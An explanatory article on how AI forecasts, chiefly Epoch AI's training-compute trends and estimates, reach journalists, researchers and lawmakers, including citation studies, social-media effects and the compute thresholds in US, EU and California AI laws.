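# How AI forecasting research reaches public and policy audiences

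## What AI forecasts are and how they reach people outside the field

An AI forecast is a stated expectation about what future AI systems will be able to do, how much computing power will go into them, or what effects they will have. It comes with a date or a rate of change and, ideally, a range of uncertainty. Researchers at nonprofits, universities and AI companies produce most technical forecasts. Legislators, journalists and the general public usually encounter them later and secondhand, as a sentence in a newspaper or a number in a government report.

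Forecasters have wanted to be useful to that wider audience for some time. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists in economics and forecasting which questions the field should take up first. The specialists rated how to make forecasts "action-guiding" among the highest priorities. The exercise was small, with 15 of the 32 people invited taking part and 12 finishing the ratings.

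### Four kinds of forecast

Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide forecasting techniques into statistical ones, which extend measured trends, and judgmental ones, which collect people's opinions. They class scenarios separately, as an auxiliary technique. In public discussion of AI, these techniques mostly appear as four products.

A *trend dataset* is a record of the past that people extend into the future. The best-known one for AI belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that started in April 2022. Its *2022 impact report* says the group aims to enable better governance through information about the timing of AI developments. By November 2026, Epoch AI had recorded 3,731 machine learning models, the oldest from 1950. The column that outsiders use most is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation,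 such as one addition or one multiplication. Researchers write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

A *capability trend line* tracks what AI models can do over time. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but developers rarely run every model on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, on one numerical scale, so that two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a score of this type. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over two years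 as over the two years before, and that the pace changed in April 2024. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, produces another trend line, the time-horizon graph, which plots the length of the tasks that models can complete.

In an *expert survey*, AI researchers estimate dates or probabilities, and the organizers report the answers in aggregate. The practice dates back to the Dartmouth conference, where AI research began and organizers polled the attendees about future progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. In a much-cited survey published in 2018, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

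A *scenario* is a narrative of one possible future, told in dated steps. AI 2027, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025, reached further into politics than any other scenario. It describes one detailed path among many, so a reader cannot score it as simply as a forecast of a date or a growth rate.

Some of these products are easier to check later than others. In the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human players in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues contrast this with many forecasts of general machine intelligence, for which there was no agreed measure. They suggest that vague targets may be one reason most earlier AI forecasts did badly.

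### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Many developers do not publish their training compute, and Epoch AI has a figure for only 1,429 (38%) of the models it tracks. When a developer gives no figure, the researchers estimate one, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods for doing so.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization rate, which is the fraction of that peak the chips actually reach. Utilization is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

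Another method counts the operations directly. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, using adjustable values called parameters that are set during training. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's output and about four more to work out corrections. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, its 2023 model, for Epoch AI to estimate the training compute both ways. The hardware method multiplies 1.72 million chip-hours by a peak of about 312 trillion operations per second and 40% utilization, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The counting method multiplies 6 by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimates differ by about 9%, which is as close as the two methods can be expected to agree.

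When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, estimators fall back on benchmark scores to infer its compute. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know, then find the compute that matches the new model's score. They assume that the new model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the known ones. If its developer has found better algorithms, the estimate will be too high.

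Each missing detail adds error to an estimate of training compute. Not knowing where utilization falls between 30 and 50% adds uncertainty of less than a factor of two. Not knowing which numerical format the chips used can add more, and Epoch AI puts that uncertainty at a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical model. Errors of a factor of two to five are therefore ordinary. Epoch labels each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 respectively in either direction. It labels GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, "speculative" because it had to rely on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. Around Epoch's central estimate of 2 × 10^25, that interval would run from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. The low end would mean that GPT-4 used less training compute than Llama 2-70B, which is implausible, so the label is probably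 better read as a grade of the evidence than as an interval fitted to GPT-4.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that people outside the company had generally overestimated its training compute, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and added that the large laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. The disclosure gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. An independent estimator who follows the subject closely and writes as Vladimir_Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he lowered his guess to about a quarter of that, assuming half the hardware and a slower numerical format.

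### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast states a quantity, the conditions under which the forecast holds, a date or rate, and the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, includes all four. It covers the training compute of notable models (those that are highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best of their time on a recognized benchmark) and of frontier models (the ten largest at any time). It reports four- to fivefold growth a year, which the researchers expect to continue in the near future "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs". They also give intervals and show how much the estimate depends on their choices. For frontier models after 2018, their preferred estimate is 4.2-fold growth a year, which excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the estimate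 to 3.3-fold. For notable language models since mid-2017, it is 9.5-fold.

Epoch also tested the rate against the recent past. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, fourfold growth a year gives 10^25 by GPT-4's release and 4 × 10^25 by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Epoch's estimates for those models were 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The match is good, although the estimates are themselves uncertain. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between threefold and sevenfold growth.

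Anyone who retells this in a sentence, such as "the computing power behind AI doubles every six months", keeps the rate but can lose everything else. The condition is the easiest part to drop, because the sentence reads well without it, but the interval is lost too. Readers may also take "computing power" to mean ability, which changes the quantity being forecast. McCandlish said, as IT之家 reported it, that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, so computing power tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expected.

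The rate itself often changes form on the way, from yearly growth to doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it is g^t times as large after t years. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 / ln g years, or in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

If compute grows 4.4-fold a year, its doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.482, or about 5.6 months. Epoch AI rounds this to "roughly every six months". The rounding makes little difference over a year or two, but over five years it reduces the projected growth in compute from about 1,650-fold to 1,024-fold.

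The table applies the formula to several of Epoch's growth rates, including one for chip sales, from *AI scaling*, and one for language models, from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Where Epoch gives a 90% interval, it is in brackets.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models since 2010 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Training compute, notable models, February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 (1.5 to 11.8) | 5.6 (3.4 to 20.5) |
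| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5 (4 to 6) | 5.2 (4.6 to 6.0) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Spending on training large models | 2.4 | 9.5 |

The first two rows have the same central figure, but the second is based on about two years of data, and its interval is wide enough to include a doubling time of 20 months. The last row shows that errors also occur in the original source. Epoch AI gives 2.4-fold annual growth in the text but "every eight months" in the heading above it, which would be 2.8-fold.

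### Four routes out of the field

AI forecasts reach people outside the field through academic citations, social media, journalism and policy documents. Other researchers cite them as premises or background. On social media, people mostly share a chart or a single claim, and caveats can get lost. Epoch AI marks speculative estimates on its graph with a small question-mark icon that is easy to miss on a phone. It also projects how many notable models will pass each level of compute, and states below the chart that the numbers are probably an undercount, but cropping the image removes that note.

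Journalists choose what to report and how to word it, sometimes with the forecaster's help. On its page *For press*, Epoch AI offers reporters data, context and on-record comment, and aims to answer within a few hours. Policy documents include laws, official reports and think tank papers. Some include a forecast, and others include a number that makes sense only in light of a forecast, such as a compute threshold, which is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Epoch AI lists the UK government and the Stanford AI Index among those who cite its research. The Index is a yearly survey of the field that reporters and officials often use as a source.

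The routes feed one another, so a forecast may pass through several intermediaries before it reaches a reader. Anthropic's disclosure, which concerned past models and was not a forecast, shows how fast this can happen. McCandlish made his statement on 4 December 2026. By the next day, a Chinese news site had carried it, and backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, had argued that it was bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The scope of the claim had also shifted within about a day. The LessWrong post said that Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part" used 10^26 FLOP or less. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the original claim covered most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, which leaves room for the largest to have used more.

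### Exposure, understanding, belief and decision

A forecast can "reach" someone in four senses. *Exposure* means the person saw it. *Understanding* means they could correctly state what it claims, including its conditions and uncertainty. *Belief* means it changed what they expect, and *decision* means they did something they would otherwise not have done. None of these guarantees the next, and they can happen in a different order. A reader can become alarmed by a forecast they have misread, and an official can copy a threshold into a draft without knowing which estimate it is based on. In the LessWrong thread, a few people saw the claim, one of them misstated it, another revised a number, and nobody made a decision because of it.

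Each kind of evidence covers only some of the steps from exposure to understanding, belief and decisions. Counts of views, shares and citations measure exposure only loosely, since a view may last a second and an author may cite a paper after reading only its abstract. Analyses of news coverage show which version of a forecast readers could have seen and whether the journalist understood it, but not what readers understood or believed. The text of a law or official report records a decision but seldom the reasons for it, and any figure it shares with a forecast may have come from another source. A case history of a single forecast can connect it to a belief or decision when the person concerned names it as a reason. But researchers tend to pick such cases because something happened, so they are a poor guide to how often forecasts have these effects. Experiments can test understanding and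 belief directly because participants are randomly assigned the version they see, but for decisions researchers mostly have to rely on what people say they would do.

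## What counts of readers, shares and citations show

Organizations that publish forecasts usually count their own audience. Epoch AI publishes its numbers in yearly impact reports. Outside researchers mainly count citations in policy documents and mentions on social media.

### Epoch AI's figures for its own reach

Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* lists 229,000 active users of the group's website that year, and the *2025 impact report* (2026) lists 987,000. The group also reported its 2024 views on Twitter (now X), with more than 8 million for its data pages, more than 1.5 million for a long report on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, and nearly 1 million for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models.

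The group also shifted toward short pieces in 2025. It produced 38 "Data Insights", each built around one chart and one takeaway, up from 14 the year before. Its newsletter went from about four issues to 40, while the number of reports and papers fell by 30%, to 14. Epoch AI says it made these changes because its readers are busy and the industry moves fast. Its audience more than quadrupled that year, but the short pieces may not be the reason, since AI was also drawing far more public attention. The most visited page was the front page of the benchmarking hub, which compares the scores of current models. The audience total counts visitors who wanted to know which model was ahead the same way as those who studied a projection of training compute.

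In 2025 Epoch staff briefed US congressional staff, the UK government's AI directorate and, at an Aspen Institute conference, members of Congress. Epoch's paying clients included the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and two investment firms, Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates. These contacts involve few people, but they are better evidence of serious interest than page views, because a client who pays for advice presumably means to use it. Outsiders rarely learn how clients use the advice, and some of the work for governments stays unpublished.

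The figure for "notable mentions in media and reports" is the hardest to interpret because Epoch's two reports conflict. Epoch claimed more than 200 mentions for 2024, but a year later it claimed 107 and described that as twice the 2024 number. The table compares the two reports.

| Epoch AI's count | In the 2024 report | In the 2025 report | Increase Epoch states | Increase calculated from the two reports |
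|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active website users | 229,000 | 987,000 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| Web domains linking to the site | 1,700 | 6,700 | 4× | 3.9× |
| Newsletter subscribers | 3,500+ | 10,300 | 2.8× | 2.9× or less |
| Twitter followers | 16,000+ | 31,000 | 2× | 1.9× or less |
| Data Insights published | 14 | 38 | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Notable mentions | 200+ | 107 | 2× | 0.5× or less |

The other rows agree well, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Epoch probably adopted a stricter definition of "notable" and recounted 2024, which would put that year at about 53. Neither report defines the term. The examples listed for 2025 include a Federal Reserve note, a *Financial Times* article and AI 2027, itself the work of forecasters who used Epoch's data. Readers can't tell from the total alone how many mentions came from outside the field.

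The larger numbers can also overstate readership. Web analytics tools generally count browsers or devices, so they can count a person with a phone and a laptop twice. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and can count the same person again later.

Epoch also has reasons to present its reach favorably, because it uses its impact reports to raise money. It was seeking up to $10 million in the 2024 report and $3 million in the 2025 one. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* opens by claiming that the group "had a direct impact on government policies". The supporting examples are consultations with a UK government department and the European Commission's research center, a British government paper that discusses Epoch's work, and evidence that Epoch submitted to a House of Lords inquiry. These are all contacts with government, not examples of policies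 that changed because of Epoch.

Some of Epoch AI's clients are AI companies, which have an interest in how people see the future of AI. Epoch's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, a report in which Epoch concluded that the obstacles to continued scaling can probably be overcome. An AI company would welcome that conclusion, but that is not evidence against it. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch discloses its clients, considers editorial independence when choosing them, and says it does not lobby or recommend policies.

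The most informative part of the 2025 report is probably the statements from people who use the research. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote that Epoch's reports often supplied numbers for an analysis of AI timelines that informs the organization's grants. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said that a report on German computing capacity had relied heavily on Epoch's data and "informed conversations with senior policymakers in Germany". Of the two, only Muehlhauser connects the research to decisions. Both statements show more about how the research is used than a view count does, but Epoch chose which statements to print, and Muehlhauser's employer is its largest listed donor.

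### How researchers find citations in policy documents

One advantage of policy citations is that outsiders can count them. Many recent studies use Overton, a database launched in 2019 that collects documents "written primarily for or by policymakers". Its sources include governments, think tanks and intergovernmental organizations such as the World Bank. Overton's software scans each document for text that looks like a reference, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works. If it finds a match, it retrieves the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign.

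*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined all of the roughly 17.5 million documents in the Overton database as of June 2025. Overton had detected a scholarly reference in only 7.7% of them. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for intergovernmental organizations and 31.0% for think tanks. Governments still account for the largest number of references because they publish 86% of the documents. Even so, a paper "cited in policy" may have been cited by a think tank researcher with no official role.

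Some of the documents in which Overton found no references surely do cite research. Its software works best on Western reference styles, and its developers chose to miss some references to avoid recording false ones. English documents make up 67% of the collection but supply 83% of the scholarly references. Murat and colleagues warn that figures for countries such as Japan and China may be low partly because the software cannot match some references.

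According to *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), matching by DOI excludes essentially every publication that lacks one. Much AI forecasting appears first, or only, on a website, so an official could quote a web chart of training compute throughout a report without adding a scholarly citation to the Overton database. Even among scientific publications, only about 3.9% have a policy citation in Overton. A lack of policy citations is therefore weak evidence that officials ignored a forecast.

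### Intergovernmental organizations as relays

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, applied this kind of analysis to AI. They collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. That is about 160 links per document, far more than the average of 1.4 scholarly references per document in Overton as a whole.

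The researchers sorted the links into four pathways, according to whether they were direct or indirect and whether they were reinforced. A direct pathway runs from an article to the policy document that cites it, while an indirect one passes through an intermediate document. A pathway is reinforced when additional links strengthen the connection. Indirect influence was important, and intergovernmental organizations were key intermediaries. Research from EU countries mainly served the EU and intergovernmental organizations, while American research supported policymaking in the United States and abroad.

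An AI forecast could reach a ministry the same way, if an international body cites the forecast in a report and the ministry then cites that report. If the report leaves out the forecast's conditions or intervals, the ministry's writers are unlikely to restore them, because they may never open the original. A count of direct citations would also miss the ministry's use of the forecast. However, the study maps these pathways for research in general and does not separate forecasts from other AI research.

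Indirect links between research and policy are easy to overstate. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, found that documents from intergovernmental organizations directly cited only 0.71% of papers published since 2015, but that 93.3% of papers were connected to those documents through chains of citations. They followed the chains in both directions, so a paper counted as connected if it cited another paper that a policy document had cited, even though that link could not have carried its findings to policymakers. Because the measure includes nearly all papers, it cannot identify which research influenced policy.

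The timing of citations is more useful. Across all subjects, Asatani and colleagues found that the United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization tended to cite new papers before smaller bodies did. In data science and AI, no single organization dominated. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' findings, since intergovernmental organizations can be important relays as a group even if none of them leads. But without a dominant organization, AI has no counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which climate projections reach many governments in an agreed form.

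### Preprints and the 5% to 40% figure

AI researchers often post papers, including many technical forecasts, as preprints, before or without peer review. Policymakers who use preprints can see forecasts sooner, but those forecasts may have had less checking.

The clearest figures come from public comments, which anyone may send to a US federal agency about a proposed rule or a request for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests. They used a language model to extract the sources and checked its performance against comments they had annotated by hand. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to works that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

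Companies cited their own research only 117 times, but 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 38% for universities. Websites were the largest category of evidence in the comments, and the researchers did not determine what those sites contained. Citations to forecasts on web pages would fall into this category, so these data don't show how common such citations are.

Tran and colleagues note that their 41.9% is close to a result by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, which they describe as a rise in the citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. That result appears to concern academic papers, not policy documents. For a closely related paper covering the same years, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), Suh, Bang and Han searched Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy",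 and checked whether each cited anything on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI. They state that they did not examine official policy documents or government publications.

Their percentage is also a share of papers, whereas the percentage for public comments is a share of citations. A paper with a hundred references counts in full even if only one of them is a preprint. For three of the ten years, the table gives the share of papers that cite at least one arXiv preprint. The last row is the sum of the regional counts, so it may count some international papers twice.

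| Region | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 44.9% | 42.2% |
| All three | 3.7% | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The combined figures come close to the "5% to 40%" in circulation, but they also fall in 2024, which the summary omits. Suh and colleagues describe South Korea's growth as uninterrupted, although their counts for the country also fall. They also give 48.1% for Europe in 2024, but the counts yield 38.4%.

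The search terms may have inflated the result. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule a system follows to choose its actions. A search for "AI" and "policy" can therefore pick up reinforcement learning papers, which cite preprints heavily and have nothing to do with government. The study shows only that academic papers mentioning AI and policy now cite preprints far more often than they did in 2015, and it provides no evidence about how often officials cite them.

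Evidence from policy documents points, if anything, the other way. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used the Overton database to study the research cited in AI policy documents and found mostly high-impact journals, such as *Nature* and *Science*. The database may contribute to this pattern, because an article in a major journal is easier to match than a report on a website. But the people who write documents for governments and international bodies also differ from those who write public comments, and they may prefer established journals.

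### Attention on social media

The company Altmetric tracks mentions of research in news reports, blogs, social media posts and policy documents, and combines them into an attention score. Färber and Tampakis (2023) explain in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* that the score rises with the number of people who mention a paper, counting each person only once per type of source. A newspaper article adds more than a blog post, which adds more than a tweet. The score also depends on who mentions the paper.

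The survey of experts' AI forecasts by Katja Grace and colleagues, then still a preprint, ranked 16th in Altmetric's list of the 100 most discussed papers of 2017. The rank is good evidence that news outlets and social media users noticed the survey, but an inaccurate article raises a paper's Altmetric score as much as an accurate one.

The publisher's name also seems to affect how much attention a paper gets. Färber and Tampakis compared AI papers by university and company researchers and found that papers with a company author received more citations and considerably more attention online. Companies may do more interesting work, or they may have better-known names and larger publicity departments. Färber and Tampakis also discuss an earlier study by Hartmann and Henkel of 15,000 conference articles from 2004 to 2016, which found that corporate and academic papers were of similar scientific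 quality. If that still holds, a forecast from a large AI company may reach more people than an equally careful one from a university.

Influencers on X have a more measurable effect. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two people, known as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly post new AI papers to large audiences. Their study, *Position*, first circulated as *Tweets to Citations*. Half of the two influencers' posts appeared within a day of the shared paper's release, too early for citations to have influenced which papers they chose.

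The two men presumably pick promising work to share, which would make a simple comparison of shared and unshared papers misleading. The researchers therefore paired each shared paper with one that neither man had posted, matching on nine characteristics. The paired papers had the same year, publication venue and open-access status, and fell into the same ranges for the number of authors and four measures of the authors' prominence. To match on topic, the researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing their content and chose the closest available paper.

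The 6,890 matched papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their counterparts. For the 955 that Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12. The "2–3 times" in the paper's abstract fits Komatsuzaki's ratio of about 2.6 but somewhat overstates the ratio for AK, who shared most of the papers, which is about 1.7.

Shared papers might still have been better in ways the matching missed. To test this, the researchers compared the scores that conference reviewers had given, which they could find for 939 of 7,222 pairs, and detected no significant difference. They then used review scores to correct their estimate. The reasoning is that a paper's quality affects both its reviews and its citations, whereas a tweet should affect only the citations. They calculated:

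effect = (H₁ − R₁) − (H₀ − R₀)

Here H₁ is the share of influencer-shared papers with high citation counts, and R₁ is the share with high review scores. H₀ and R₀ are the same shares for the matched papers. Before the correction, sharing raised a paper's chance of having above-median citations by 19 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 24) and its chance of reaching the top tenth by 9 points. The correction made these effects smaller, but all of them stayed above zero.

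This is fairly strong evidence for an observational study, but the nine characteristics do not include the authors' employers. Several of the people whose work the influencers shared most were employed by Microsoft or Google, and company papers attract extra citations anyway. Some of the apparent effect of a tweet could therefore be the effect of a company name. Controlling for review scores may not correct for that, because many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. Weissburg and colleagues also mention two randomized trials in which tweeting about papers made no significant difference to citations. Those trials had no comparable influencers, so they did not test whether a post by AK would do more.

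A citation in this study means that another researcher mentioned the paper. In *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, Dorta-González (2025) analyzed nearly 150,000 articles on policy topics and found that academic citations were the strongest predictor of policy citations. Articles with more mentions in news reports and blogs also tended to have more policy citations, but those with more mentions on X tended to have fewer. Popularity on X may therefore help a forecast reach researchers, and through them policymakers, but a large number of shares there is a poor sign that officials will cite it.

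### What a citation leaves open

A citation in a government report does not show whether the cited work influenced the report's recommendations. A writer who cites a projection of training compute may have studied it and changed a recommendation because of it, copied the reference from an earlier report, or settled on the recommendation first and then looked for a source to support it.

Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's analysis of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, which Love explains as a way to build a record that would stand up in court. These citations are to comments, not research, but they show that officials can cite something mainly to prove they considered it.

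Another finding suggests that political positions influence which research people cite. Furnas and colleagues, whose work Tran's group also summarizes, compared congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two main US parties. Only 5% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both. This could be because each side chooses sources that fit its position, but the two sides also write about different subjects. On the other hand, a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency found that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. This suggests that evidence sometimes matters, although people may overstate their respect for it.

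A scientist's standing also affects whether policy documents cite their work. In climate modeling, Asatani and colleagues paired papers by scientists whom intergovernmental organizations cite heavily with papers by other researchers on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited 50% of the heavily cited scientists' papers and 28% of the others. More than a third of the heavily cited scientists had also written for the IPCC, so some of the citations may reflect familiarity with the scientists as much as the strength of their results. Influence is less concentrated in AI, where the top 3.5% of policy-cited scientists account for 30% of the cited papers, compared with the top 0.6% in climate modeling.

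A forecast can also have influence without being cited. An official who hears a growth rate at one of Epoch's briefings may use it for years without recording its source. To show that a forecast changed a decision, a researcher would need drafts from before and after the forecast arrived, or a credible account from someone involved. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence in AI comments had affected regulators, because many of the proposals in their sample had not yet led to any regulation.

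## Compute estimates in laws and government reports

Several laws now use compute thresholds to determine which AI developers have duties toward the government. The legal texts rarely explain where these thresholds came from, though people often credit them to Epoch AI's data. Figures in official reports are easier to trace because the reports cite their sources.

### The American threshold of 10^26

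Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions.

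Like most executive orders, this one names no source for its numbers, so the text doesn't support the common claim that the 10^26 threshold was based on Epoch's data. The claim is plausible, because the threshold was about five times Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the largest well-known model, or roughly a year ahead of it at the growth rate of the time. But the drafters could have reached the same number in other ways. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had already used 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible cutoff in July 2023. An earlier policy proposal with the same number is better evidence of where the threshold came from than a dataset from which someone could have derived it, though it isn't proof. The threshold for biological models can't have come from the trend in general-purpose models. It is a thousand times lower, presumably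 because somebody judged biological models to be more dangerous for their size.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other lawmakers and officials kept using the 10^26 threshold. The Biden administration had put it into the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule issued that same month, which the Trump administration dropped in May. California then adopted it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The California definition covers models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". This wording nearly matches that of the revoked order, which is good evidence that the legislators took the threshold from earlier legal texts rather than deriving it again from data. No known model had passed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, but two publicly available models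 were thought to have done so by April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The version it passed combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a transparency law must still specify who it covers, and a fixed compute threshold can become outdated like any other detailed rule.

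Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a review of the law's first year, that California's choices may matter well beyond the state. In November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations for strengthening the law. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes baseline standards for all AI companies and state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. If California adopts these ideas as described, companies' duties would depend less on a count of computing operations and more on what the companies and their models do.

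### Europe's 10^25 and 10^23

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds this, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

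The Act gives no source for 10^25 either. Specialists who later advised the Commission could only infer the reason, writing that the threshold was "likely established" to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4 is only twice the threshold, and its uncertainty is much larger than a factor of two. Developers don't need Epoch's estimates to know whether they are over the threshold, because they must count their own compute. Outside estimates matter more to legislators choosing a threshold, and to regulators trying to predict how many models it will cover or to find models that developers have not reported.

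The Commission's question-and-answer page on general-purpose models credits Epoch for the estimate that training a model above the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission used the estimate after the threshold was already law, to explain how expensive such models are, so the citation is not evidence that Epoch's data determined the threshold.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that added a much lower threshold. A model that can generate text, speech, images or video will normally count as "general-purpose" if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The Commission did explain this threshold, saying that developers typically use about this much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. If compute is approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens, a model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. That is a lot of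 text for such a small model, although some developers do train small models on that much.

| Legal text | Threshold | What it triggers | Basis given for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | None |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | Model normally counts as general-purpose | Typical compute for a billion-parameter model |
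| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Transparency and safety duties | None |

### Epoch's director as an adviser to the EU

Epoch's influence on the EU is easier to document for the period after the Act passed. In September 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, began assembling 15 outside experts to help apply the rules on general-purpose models. They worked closely with the EU AI Office, which enforces those rules, until June 2025. One of their six studies was about compute thresholds, and its four authors included Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI.

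*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) relies on Epoch's data throughout. It uses Epoch's finding that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year to work out how often regulators should revise the threshold. At fourfold growth, compute doubles in six months, so a regulator who reviews the threshold twice a year has to allow for a doubling between reviews. The paper also uses Epoch's data to predict how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, the lowest bound of its intervals was 25 models and the highest was 2,007.

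They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought a threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator could examine them closely. The forecast supports this recommendation less firmly than they imply. Near the bottom of the interval, the EU AI Office would have had only slightly more models to examine than they wanted, but near the top it would have had more than it could handle. Elsewhere they write that "aggressive projections" indicate hundreds of models by 2026, without conveying how wide the interval is.

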